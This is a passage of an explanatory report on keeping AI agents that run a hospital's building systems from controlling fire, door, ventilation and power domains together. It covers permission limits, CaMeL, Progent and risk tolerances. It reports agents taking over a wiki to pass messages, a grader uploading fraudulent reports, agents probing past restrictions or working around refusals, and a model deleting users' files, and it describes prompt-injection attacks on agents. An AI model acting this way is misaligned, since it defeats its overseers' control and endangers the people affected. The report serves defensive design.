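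Blocking the internal service would still have left the agents other places to exchange messages. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents also used outside wiki sites as message boards, and Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that a group of them had taken over a German wiki. In a hospital, agents could exchange messages through a work-order system that several of them can read and write.

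OpenAI has since barred models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved the way it grades their behaviour, and extended its monitoring to all such runs. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, argues that whenever a scoring program misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat and makes it more likely next time. In the hospital-bed case, the AI grader accepted some of the responses and rejected others. In the newest of the 19 incidents, a grader itself tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

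### Are newer models better at staying within bounds?

Newer models can be worse at respecting restrictions at first. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model for long, open-ended tasks that kept probing its surroundings after it met a restriction, where earlier models had tended to stop. Its persistence helped it with hard mathematics but also gave it more chances to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further to behave well on long tasks, and rebuilt parts of its monitoring. It then restored limited access.

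A developer can thus reduce the problem in a given model, but a hospital should expect the rate to rise with some new versions and fall with others. Lists of incidents don't reveal the rate. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gathers 24 cases from public documents, 21 of them from reports by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Of those 21, 13 concern a model called Mythos Preview, 7 concern Opus 4.7 and 1 concerns Opus 4.6. These counts depend not only on how often each model misbehaved but also on how much work it did and how much Anthropic chose to report. For a fair comparison, a buyer would need the old and new versions' results on the same test, preferably one that includes locked doors and stuck dampers.

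### From websites to doors and fans

The OpenAI incidents described above all took place in software, and most involved models in training or evaluation. In the July incident, OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards and asked the agents to break into systems. A building agent with a routine job and the supplier's normal safeguards would probably misbehave less often, but nobody can estimate the difference from 19 cases without knowing how many tasks went well.

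Released models have caused damage too. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and databases without their consent. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so its details may be unreliable. If it is right, the model used write access that ordinary customers had given it for one purpose to delete data unrelated to that purpose.

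Some features of buildings would make such behaviour more dangerous. An agent that reaches an OT network may not even need a password. Software owners can often restore a deleted file from a backup, but a hospital can't undo an hour without smoke extraction. Slow detection would also matter more. OpenAI took more than two months to notice the payment from the wallet. If the door log contains a valid unlock command from the agent's account, the hospital might not notice that the command was unjustified.

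People in the hospital walk past doors and feel when a room is too warm, so they may catch a physical mistake that would go unseen on a server. Key switches and other physical barriers stop a persistent agent just as they stop a remote intruder. If the fire panel's only link to the building's other systems is the relay wire to the fans, the agent cannot log in to the panel from those systems.

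## Can limits on an agent's permissions preserve the separation?

Limits on an agent's permissions can preserve most of the separation between domains if something other than the AI model enforces them and no single agent can write to several domains. They work less well when two permitted actions are dangerous together, or when a limit depends on a busy person reading every request.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for computer security. The best known is least privilege, the rule that each program or person gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that adjusts ward temperatures, for example, should not have permission to open locks. Another is separation of privilege, the rule that a sensitive action should require two keys held by different parties. To open the hospital tower's drug store, the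 door system could require both a request from the agent and a pharmacist's card. The second key adds no protection if the agent can also produce the card's code.

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted users to share as little machinery as possible, because everyone who depends on a shared part suffers when it fails. The same applies to the machinery that enforces permissions. If one gateway enforces the agent's limits in all four of the tower's domains, one mistake in its settings can remove all of those limits.

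### Five limits, from strongest to weakest

For any limit, a hospital should ask what enforces it and whether the agent could change the enforcer.

| Limit on the agent | What enforces it | Could the agent change the enforcer? |
|---|---|---|
| No connection | a missing cable | no, though a person could add a cable or carry a message |
| One-way data export | hardware such as a data diode, or a firewall rule | not the hardware, but possibly the firewall, with a stolen password |
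| Advice only | the agent has no account that can write, so staff make the changes | no, unless it finds someone else's password |
| Write access within fixed bounds | a fixed program in the equipment's controller | only if it can also reprogram the controller |
| Human approval of each action | software that holds a command until a person accepts it | not if approval needs a separate login, but the agent may write the description that the person reads |

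Fixed bounds limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't improve its judgement. Suppose a ward controller accepts only set points between 20 and 24 °C and changes of at most 1 °C an hour. If a forged work order persuades the agent to turn the heating off, the lowest set point it can request is 20 °C, and getting there from 24 °C takes at least four hours.

The order in the table is approximate. A person can catch a command that is within bounds but wrong for a particular patient, which a fixed program can't do. The two limits work best together, with the program rejecting anything outside the bounds before a person has to look at it.

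For closed-loop control of ventilation, Neubauer and colleagues would let a language model explain the controller's actions, translate an operator's wishes and suggest slow adjustments, but not make the final decision. They also recommend hard-coded safety limits outside the model.

### A permission table for the tower

The tower could use two agents, one for ventilation and one for the battery, with these permissions between them:

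| Equipment | What an agent may read | What an agent may change | What stops it from doing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward and office ventilation | temperatures and faults | set points from 20 to 24 °C, by up to 1 °C an hour (ventilation agent only) | limits in the ventilation controllers |
| Operating theatre ventilation | temperatures, air pressure and faults | nothing, but it may draft a change for an engineer | no write account |
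| Smoke fans and dampers | positions and faults | nothing | no command path from the agents, and the fire panel's priority |
| Fire alarm | alarms and faults | nothing | one-way hardware |
| Doors | the number of people on each floor | nothing | the door system exports only the counts |
| Battery | charge, electricity prices and meter readings | charging and discharging above 50% (battery agent only) | a limit in the battery's own controller |
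| Generators and breakers | status | nothing | no command path from the agents |
| Work orders | answers to fixed questions about the text | new drafts | no permission to edit or approve orders |
| The agents' own permissions and logs | nothing | nothing | two administrators from different departments must approve any change |

The 50% limit protects the battery reserve for the smoke fans described in the earlier example. The ventilation row gives the language model more access than Neubauer and colleagues recommend. A more cautious hospital could give that write access to a predictive controller instead and let the language model only advise. Predictive controllers produced most of the reliable savings in field trials.

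The agents also need narrow tools. If the ventilation agent could use the operator's screen, it could click on anything an operator can. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that fine-grained access rules don't suit every agent that works through a screen or browser. It treats least privilege as necessary but recommends combining it with a defence that separates instructions from data.

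### Narrow messages and short-lived credentials

Agents in different domains sometimes need information from one another. A broker, a small fixed program between them, can limit what they exchange. For example, the ventilation agent might request the number of people on the fourth floor, and the broker would return a whole number from 0 to 500. Someone who has hijacked the door system could send a false number and make the floor stuffy, but couldn't send text that the ventilation agent might follow as an instruction.

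Passwords are another weak point, because an agent may find one in an old document. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk. An engineer could approve a credential that works for one fan, for one type of command, for half an hour. If the agent needs two of these a week, stolen copies would work for at most 1 hour that week, compared with all 168 for a permanent password.

A short-lived credential can still authorise a bad command before it expires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes a similar point about credentials in general, and advises security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for and whether its task is within bounds. The service that issues the credentials also becomes a component the domains share, so each domain should be able to refuse a credential that exceeds that domain's limits.

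### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. Tallam and Miller (2025) describe the design in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. If a nurse reported that theatre 3 was stuffy, it would work like this:

1. A privileged model reads only the nurse's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that checks the temperature, looks up the latest work order, asks whether the damper is faulty and, if so, books a technician.
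2. A quarantined model reads the work order and answers the question about the damper. It can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before each command.

In the earlier example of a confused deputy, a contractor's note persuaded the agent to unlock a door. Here the program has no step that unlocks doors, and the note can't add one. The note can still cause a false answer about the damper, so that a technician is sent for no reason. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering, because the text selects one of the paths already in the program.

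Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that a system can be insecure even when each of its agents has this protection. They built a system from a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents handled this text as untrusted data, but the coordinator included it in its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the data to the outsider.

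They proved that any hierarchy of such agents has this weakness if it reads untrusted data and its agents can pass results to one another in their requests. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels, much like the broker in the tower.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while reading text that contains planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These figures are averages across five models that differed widely in how vulnerable they were. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that the GPT-5.5 result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark.

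CaMeL's protection lowered the success rate on 112 tasks involving industrial equipment by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write its program before any results come back, so it can't easily adapt to unexpected ones.

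### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a fixed program that checks each of an agent's commands against written rules and blocks any command that no rule allows. A rule might allow the agent to set ward temperatures, but only from 20 to 24.

A language model drafts the rules for each task and can propose changes as it gets more information. A separate program first checks whether a change would allow any command that the old rules blocked. If it would, someone has to approve the change; otherwise it takes effect automatically. In the tower, a planted note could lead the model to request access to a lock, but someone would still have to approve the request.

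On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful as before. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the system automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attacks succeeded.

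The protection depends on the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and that malicious text could cause an update to loosen them. Progent's check for expansions of permissions deals with the second problem only if the approver rejects the bad expansions.

#### Newer tests

Later tests gave less favourable results. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested several defences in which each model had to write its own rules or programs. They used 15 open models, 13 of them small enough to run cheaply on local computers. Their alternative, CapLite, uses fixed code to derive the rules from the tool descriptions. Before the agent reads any outside text, CapLite determines which changes the agent will make. It accepts a recipient, amount or device only if the user named it.

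| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks out of 13,935 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 |

Progent's rules let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models. Larger models didn't write safer rules, and within one family the attack success rate against Progent rose from 3.0% to 14.2% as the models grew. CaMeL's failures were mostly safer, because a badly written program doesn't run.

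*INFUSE* (2026) found still weaker protection. It tested adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on five models and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. Progent also cut completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with task data. The paper limits this finding to its own versions, which worked at the level of the shell, a text interface through which an agent can run many kinds of program. Rules about named tools may give little protection when one tool, such as the shell, can do almost anything. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *AutoDojo* that fixed benchmarks often overstate how well defences work, although some limits on an agent's actions held up better than other methods.

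These results support using rules that engineers write once rather than rules that a model writes for each task. Such fixed rules are more practical for building controls than for office work, because a tower has a known list of fans, locks and batteries that rarely changes. Engineers can also test the rules before the agent starts work. A fixed range for the ward temperatures blocks hardly any useful work, because no legitimate task needs 35 °C.

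### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a quick test. Unless a person or another reliable check supervises the agent, it should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes material from sources the owner can't trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

A single agent that reads contractors' notes, connects to the building systems and changes set points has all three. The hospital could remove one of them by giving the agent only sensor readings and notes from approved staff, by running it on a simulated building instead of the real one, or by having staff confirm every change.

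Meta's rule is easy to apply, but it covers only the worst consequences of prompt injection. An agent that reads only temperature sensors can satisfy the rule and still prop open a theatre door to cool the room. Meta also acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to agents that work in the background, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. An agent that runs a building overnight works in the background.

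### What government agencies advise

The December 2025 guidance on AI from CISA and its partners is written for owners of critical infrastructure, but its definition of operational technology includes building management, fire control and door access systems.

The agencies prefer designs that push data out or pass it through a broker, so that the AI doesn't have standing access to the equipment network. If the data has to reach a business network, they recommend one-way transfer and a buffer that staff can audit.

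They also want every process that uses AI to be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide beforehand how poor the AI's results must be before they switch it off, and include its failures in their emergency procedures. For example, the ward controllers could return to a fixed timetable if the agent sends three rejected commands in an hour.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they aren't reliable enough and can invent false information. By safety, the agencies mean physical safety. Their advice clearly rules out an agent that decides whether to start the smoke fans. It is less clear whether it applies to ventilation, where a two-degree difference matters little in an office but could harm a premature baby.

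The guidance describes language models as used mainly in business networks, to analyse exported data. An agent that changes set points goes beyond that typical use. The agencies don't forbid this. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice, and that closer links between automated actions raise the risk of cascading failures. They set no limit on how many domains one AI may control, and their guidance is voluntary.

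### Giving each agent an identity

The agencies also want logs to distinguish the AI from people and ordinary machines. That would help investigators after the contractor's note led the AI to unlock the door, but they would also need the log to show which request led to the command.

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked for comments on a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. According to Biometric Update, topics include how an agent proves its identity, how a person delegates access to it, and how investigators can later establish what it did. The project would produce a practice guide with worked examples. The comment period closed in April, and in June the NCCoE's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as a possibility.

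In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications standards, announced a group on trust and identity for AI agents. ITU scheduled the group's first two meetings for Paris in November and Geneva in January 2027. It plans a roadmap for standards but, as The Next Web (2026) notes, can't force anyone to adopt them.

*What ITU's New Trust Framework for Agentic AI Means for Building Automation* explains that the secure version of BACnet, the common building protocol, already requires devices to prove their identity with digital certificates and refuses those without one. Work on more detailed permissions is still under way. A damper controller can use the certificate to identify the device connected to it, but cannot use it to check whether the nurse's request justified the command. ITU considers identity insufficient because the harder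 question is when to trust an agent to act.

### Safe separately, dangerous together

Permissions that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose a hospital keeps the air pressure in an operating theatre 15 pascals above that in the corridor to keep dirty air out (the figures here are invented). It lets an agent reduce the theatre's air supply at night, which lowers the difference by 8 pascals. Later it also lets the agent hold open one of the theatre's two lobby doors for deliveries, which lowers it by 10. Either change alone leaves the theatre at higher pressure than the corridor, but both at once would leave it 3 pascals lower, and dirty air would flow in.

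Either change alone leaves the pressure in the theatre higher than in the corridor, by 7 or 5 pascals. Together, they leave it 3 pascals lower, so corridor air flows into the theatre even though the agent never exceeded its permissions.

Engineers could check every pair of permissions, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With five permissions in each of four domains, a single agent has 20 permissions and 190 possible pairs. Four separate agents have ten pairs each, or 40 in total, because the other 150 pairs span two domains. Separate agents could still make the two changes that such a pair allows on the same night by coincidence, but one misleading note to one agent couldn't cause both.

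A better safeguard is a limit on the result. A fixed program could measure the pressure difference and refuse any change that would bring it below 5 pascals, whichever agent requested the change. This works for dangers the engineers have thought of.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with documents. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and later asks to send the report to the auditor. A check on that action alone would pass it, because the tool, recipient and file name all look fine. The paper's monitor instead tracks what went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and using it to block actions reduced unsafe results for one agent from 43.3% to 5.0%.

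### When approval becomes routine

People are an unreliable last barrier. Hossain and colleagues also asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject an agent's requests. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. With a full log of the agent's earlier steps, they approved 32.5%, and with a summary of the combined consequences, 24.2%. The study was too small to show that the summary was better than the log, but both did much better than the ordinary prompt. With the summary, the median decision took 33 seconds, twice as long as with the ordinary prompt, and volunteers approved slightly fewer legitimate requests.

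In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond its assigned task. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40.3% of these overreaching actions.

Another group wrote standing rules first, but they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed decisions they might otherwise have made calmly. They then approved 66.8% of the agent's requests to take actions outside its task. They felt no less in control than the other groups.

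Hospital engineers know their equipment better than these participants did, and might catch more. But 39% of the actions in Yan's test and half of the requests in the other study were bad. Bad actions and requests would be much rarer in a real building, so an engineer would have less reason to stay alert.

Suppose the tower's agents make 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 is unsafe. That is about 37 unsafe requests a year. An engineer who approves 40% of unsafe requests would let through about 15 of them. At 33 seconds each, reading all the requests would take 55 minutes a day. If fixed bounds settled 95 of the 100, the engineer could spend 11 minutes on each of the other five in the same total time.

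Unless agents ask for approval less often, people tend to stop checking the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents that worked with files, and found that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent acted without a prompt, and some users had chosen this to avoid hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to finish rather than growing trust. Even when a user refuses a command, the agent still has its goal. One person interviewed for that study refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another route.

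### Exceptions that nobody removes

Permissions also grow over time. If an engineer gives the agent access to a locked plant room for one repair, leaving the permission in place is easier than granting it again next month. Tallam and Miller describe a related problem in large organisations, where rules for hundreds of tools become inconsistent and duplicated, with no central audit.

If the hospital adds one lasting exception every two weeks and removes none, it will have 78 after three years. If each exception expires after 30 days, about two will be in force at any time, few enough for an engineer to check against each other. The door or ventilation system itself has to enforce the expiry date, so that the agent can't extend its own exceptions.

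## When do the benefits justify joining domains?

An owner should let one AI system command two domains only if the benefit requires joint control and outweighs the added risk, and if an independent safeguard still works when the AI fails. In the hospital tower, ordinary ventilation and the battery can meet these conditions. Fire protection and door locks can't, because one-way signals and fixed programs already provide most of the benefit of joining them.

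### Three positions

Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* describes a range of engineers' views on integrated safety systems. The strictest view is that control and safety should have different sensors, controllers and valves, made by different manufacturers and programmed by different people. The best reason for this is that the owner doesn't have to know how often the control system fails. That matters a great deal for an AI whose failure rate nobody has measured, although separate equipment can still share a mistake in its specification.

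A second group would share equipment if the supplier can show that a control failure won't disable the safety functions. ABB's Duran adds in Automation World's *Process Automation* (2015) that operators can't respond well without information from the safety system. Sharing can also add protection. Suppose a tank has one level sensor and valve for normal filling and another pair to stop an overflow. If both controllers receive both readings, either reading can close both valves. Control Engineering's conditions are that the safety controller powers the sensors and receives their signals first, and that the control system takes the safe action if it loses those signals.

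The third position is full integration, on the grounds that coordination itself prevents harm. Its supporters can point to the order in which smoke fans and dampers have to move, and to the Berkeley controller's trouble during the wildfire. In a chemical plant, pumps may have to stop after a safety shutdown, and engineers can program that more easily in an integrated system. An AI might also coordinate equipment in situations that nobody had programmed it for.

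Domains do need to coordinate, as supporters of integration argue. But most of these examples needed a signal or a fixed sequence, and neither requires an AI with write access to everything. The second position works for controllers that engineers can test thoroughly. For a general-purpose AI, nobody yet has an accepted way to make the demonstration that position requires, so complete separation is the better starting point for safety functions.

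### Five steps to a decision

Suppose a supplier offers the hospital an AI that would control ventilation and power together and save $200,000 a year. Giving the AI write access to the fire alarm as well would save another $20,000 a year. It would switch off smoke detectors during dusty building work to prevent false alarms, and switch them on again afterward. Both figures are invented.

1. **Name the gain.** The hospital should do this for each permission. The supplier's total of $220,000 hides the fact that access to the fire alarm contributes only $20,000.

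2. **Find the least access that yields it.** The AI could read the work orders, list the detectors that need switching off, and remind a technician to switch them on again. If that saved $15,000, write access would be worth only the remaining $5,000.

3. **List the new shared causes.** A work order with the wrong floor, a planted instruction or a bad update could now affect the detectors and the ventilation together.

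4. **Estimate the added risk.** This is the number of serious fires a year, multiplied by the rise in the fire protection's probability of failure on demand and by the loss if the protection fails.

5. **Check that an independent safeguard can still act.** The hospital should assume that the AI gives the worst commands its permissions allow, which is a harder test than assuming it is switched off. Sprinklers pass if they open by their own heat and the AI can't close their water supply.

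For the fourth step, suppose the tower has one serious fire every 100 years and loses $100 million if its fire protection fails. The protection now fails 1 time in 100. With the AI, detectors would also be off by mistake in 5% of serious fires. By the same arithmetic as for the boiler, the protection would then fail about 6 times in 100.

added cost = 0.01 × (0.06 − 0.01) × $100,000,000 = $50,000 a year

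Access to the fire alarm therefore saves $20,000 a year but costs $50,000, so the hospital gains $170,000 a year with it and $200,000 without it. Because $170,000 is still a good return, an owner who judges the package as a whole could easily accept a permission that loses $30,000 a year.

The break-even point is a rise of 0.02, because 0.01 × 0.02 × $100 million = $20,000. If a technician with a reminder can achieve $15,000 of the saving, the break-even rise falls to 0.005.

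A 5% figure is plausible even if the AI gives bad commands for only one hour in 1,000, as in the earlier example, because building work both starts fires and gives staff a reason to switch off detectors. If the AI misreads a work order for welding, it may leave the detectors off where a fire is most likely. If the hours of bad commands had nothing to do with fires, the added cost would be only about $1,000 a year.

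The hospital therefore needs to know how often the AI fails during fires, which could be far more often than it does on average. The hospital can't learn this from experience because it has only one real fire a century. To show with 95% confidence that the AI disables the protection in fewer than 2% of fires, testers would need about 150 realistic simulated fires without one such failure.

### Why money doesn't settle risks to life

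The $100 million loss has to include deaths as well as damage. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently values preventing one death at $14.2 million, for analyses based on 2025 prices. At that value, seven deaths would account for the whole loss. Twenty deaths would raise it to $284 million and lower the break-even rise from 0.02 to about 0.007.

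Multiplying by a small probability can also make preventing a catastrophe seem worth little. The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. According to the checklist, eliminating that risk for the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283, at 2003 values.

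But British law requires the company to take a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE considers a disproportion factor of more than 10 unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

In the tower, the safety measure is keeping the AI out of the fire alarm, which costs the hospital $20,000 in lost benefits. With a factor of 10, the hospital could drop this measure only if letting the AI in raised the probability of failure by less than 0.002, a tenth of the break-even figure. To show that, testers would need to run about 1,500 simulated fires without a failure.

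HSE also won't accept a cost calculation as an argument against established good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors, said that relaxing existing controls would be exceptional, and it ruled out accepting a less protected option because it was significantly cheaper.

#### Tolerable-risk limits

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three regions. The owner must reduce an unacceptable risk whatever the benefits of the activity, except in extraordinary circumstances. A tolerable risk may continue if the owner has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that the regulator doesn't usually ask the owner to reduce it further.

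| Boundary | Chance of death per person per year |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable, for workers | above 1 in 1,000 |
| Unacceptable, for the public | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable, for both | below about 1 in a million |

The public limit applies to people who bear a risk in the wider interest of society. HSE describes all these figures as guidelines to be applied with common sense.

Suppose a patient on a long-stay ward in the tower can't walk and has a 1 in 5 chance of dying in a serious fire if the protection fails. The patient's yearly risk of dying in such a fire is now 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000. With the AI in control of the detectors, it becomes 0.01 × 0.06 × 0.2, or about 1 in 8,300, which is over the public limit. The hospital would then have to refuse the permission even if giving the AI control saved $20 million.

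Under a separate criterion, HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The frequency of a serious fire with failed protection would rise from once in 10,000 years to about once in 1,700, so the risk in a tower where such a fire could kill 50 people would exceed this limit too. HSE derived the criterion from industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames and warns that it may not suit very different risks, so for a hospital it is only a comparison.

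HSE combines risk limits with cost comparisons because each works badly alone. A cost comparison sets no upper bound on the risk to one person, and a limit can lead regulators to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases. A third approach, requiring the best available technology everywhere, would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories.

The limits rarely decide a case by themselves, since most British industries stay well below them. They are useful here mainly because they protect the patient who gains nothing from the savings and would find it hardest to escape, whereas the cost calculation measures the hospital's overall gain.

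### The six pairs

The table applies the procedure to every pair of domains in the tower. The fourth column assumes that one AI can command both.

| Pair | Gain | Least access that yields most of it | New shared cause | Safeguard that must still work | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire and security | escape doors open in a fire | one-way signal from the fire panel to the locks | a misread order leaves detectors off and escape doors locked | key release that cuts power to the lock | fixed link, no AI commands |
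| Fire and ventilation | fans and dampers control smoke | tested program in a listed controller | detectors off and smoke fans on the wrong setting | firefighters' manual controls | fixed program, no AI commands |
| Fire and power | enough energy for the smoke fans | one-way signal that states how much they need | detectors off and the battery empty | the alarm's own batteries and the emergency generator | one-way signal, no AI commands to the fire system |
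| Security and ventilation | less ventilation in empty rooms | read access to a count of people | a count stuck at zero locks the clinics and turns down the fans | carbon dioxide sensor and door keys | AI reads the count and commands only ventilation |
| Security and power | lights off in empty areas | read access to the count, and control of lighting only | one wrong count turns off lights and locks doors | emergency lighting and door keys | AI commands lighting, but no locks or their circuits |
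| Ventilation and power | cooling at cheaper times | write access to set points and the battery, read access to prices | one bad forecast empties the battery and overheats wards | fixed limits in each controller and the emergency generator | joint commands within limits |

Only the last pair justifies joint commands, because shifting the cooling to cheaper hours requires the controller to plan the set points and the battery together. Even here, the operating theatres, generators and breakers should stay off limits, as in the permission table.

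Fire and ventilation systems are the hardest pair to separate because they have to act together. But the smoke-control sequence should stay the same from one test to the next, which rules out an AI that can adjust it.

The connection between security and power is less obvious. The locks on some wards open when they lose power, so an AI with no account on the door system could still unlock those doors if it could open the right breaker. A hospital should therefore check what each circuit feeds, including any labelled "lighting", before it gives an AI control of any of them.

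### What can change the decision

Some commands are easy to reverse. If the AI makes an office too warm, the occupants will probably complain within the hour, and the next command can cool it. But if it unlocks the drug store and someone steals morphine, relocking the door won't recover the morphine. Reversible commands also let the hospital count the AI's mistakes without much harm, which is a good reason to begin with offices.

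Whether a person counts as a safeguard depends on how much time there is to respond. If a ward takes three hours to become dangerously hot and an engineer can reach the plant room in 30 minutes, the hospital can rely partly on the engineer. But smoke can fill a corridor in minutes, so an approval button or an engineer on call can't replace automatic protection.

An AI can also use the available time better without controlling anything. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) studies the hazard of a leak while a ship takes on hydrogen fuel. Hydrogen becomes flammable at about 4% in air. Ordinary sensors show only the current concentration, and a detailed simulation of the gas takes hours.

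Their AI first estimates the size of the leak from early readings. Within seconds, a second model forecasts where the gas will spread and estimates how uncertain that forecast is. Operators can use the forecast to act before the gas reaches the flammable limit. If the gas does reach that limit, a conventional controller shuts down the fuelling, whatever the AI has forecast.

This is a good pattern for the hospital's fire alarm, because the AI's benefit comes from reading data and the independent safeguard works without the AI. But Flehmig and colleagues tested the models on data from an experimental channel because they knew of no open data from a ship. Their AI and the shutdown controller can also share sensors, so a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings.

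Running equipment by hand matters most when the AI is unavailable for more than a few hours. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) asks what would happen if a supplier's service disappeared overnight after a fall in the AI market. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial sites, but the question doesn't depend on Dragos's products. If the hospital can't run its wards for a month without the AI, it should count the cost of that month against the savings.

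A person who takes over can also make things worse. ISO/IEC (2024), two international standards bodies, describe a driver who takes over from a self-driving car because it seems unreasonably slow, without knowing that there is black ice on the road. In the tower, an engineer might discharge a battery without knowing that the AI was keeping it full because the generator was out for repair. Manual control is a better safeguard if the engineer can see why the AI chose its last setting.

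The AI's failure rate is the most uncertain number in the calculation. HSE says that some inputs to a cost-benefit analysis can vary by a factor of three or more, and its withdrawn guidance for inspectors put the uncertainty in accident frequencies at tenfold or more. Suppose the hospital estimates that the AI raises the fire protection's probability of failure by 0.002. That would cost $2,000 a year, and the $20,000 saving would look attractive. If the true rise were ten times as large, it would cost $20,000 a year and cancel the saving.

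The same error can affect both ventilation and power. Suppose the hospital expects such an error to close its clinics for a day once every two years, at a cost of $40,000 each time. This adds an expected loss of $20,000 a year, a tenth of the gain. If these errors were ten times as frequent, they would cancel the gain. The hospital would soon notice, because its clinics would close five times a year, whereas an error in the fire estimate could go unnoticed for a century.

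Uncertainty should therefore count more heavily against giving the AI access to fire protection than against giving it access to ventilation. HSE told its inspectors to expect precaution when the uncertainty is large or the worst case could harm many people. For the tower, this means keeping the systems separate until there is evidence that the AI is safe, even if no one has shown that it is dangerous.

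The hospital can gather some of this evidence itself. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. These measures could support a safety analysis but not replace one. The hospital also needs records from the equipment. Lee warns that without them, investigators may be unable to tell whether an attack, a fault or an operator's mistake caused an incident.

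### Standards for AI in safety systems

No finished functional-safety standard specifies how a building owner can prove that an AI is reliable enough to run a fire alarm. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in such systems, provides information and a way to classify AI but sets no requirements. According to the report, some existing safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

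The report classifies AI partly by its role, which it calls a usage level. The tower examples below are additions.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the tower |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | can make automatic decisions in a safety system | switches smoke detectors on and off |
| A2 | works in a safety system without making its decisions | diagnoses faults in the fire panel |
| B1 and B2 | helps engineers develop a safety system | drafts the fire panel's program |
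| C | is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | changes how often a boiler's pressure cut-out has to act |
| D | has no effect on the safety function because of sufficient separation | adjusts office temperatures, with the fire panel able to override it |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known methods reduced the risk enough when the report came out. ISO/IEC expect deep-learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III. A general-purpose language model that writes its own sequence of actions seems likely to be Class III.

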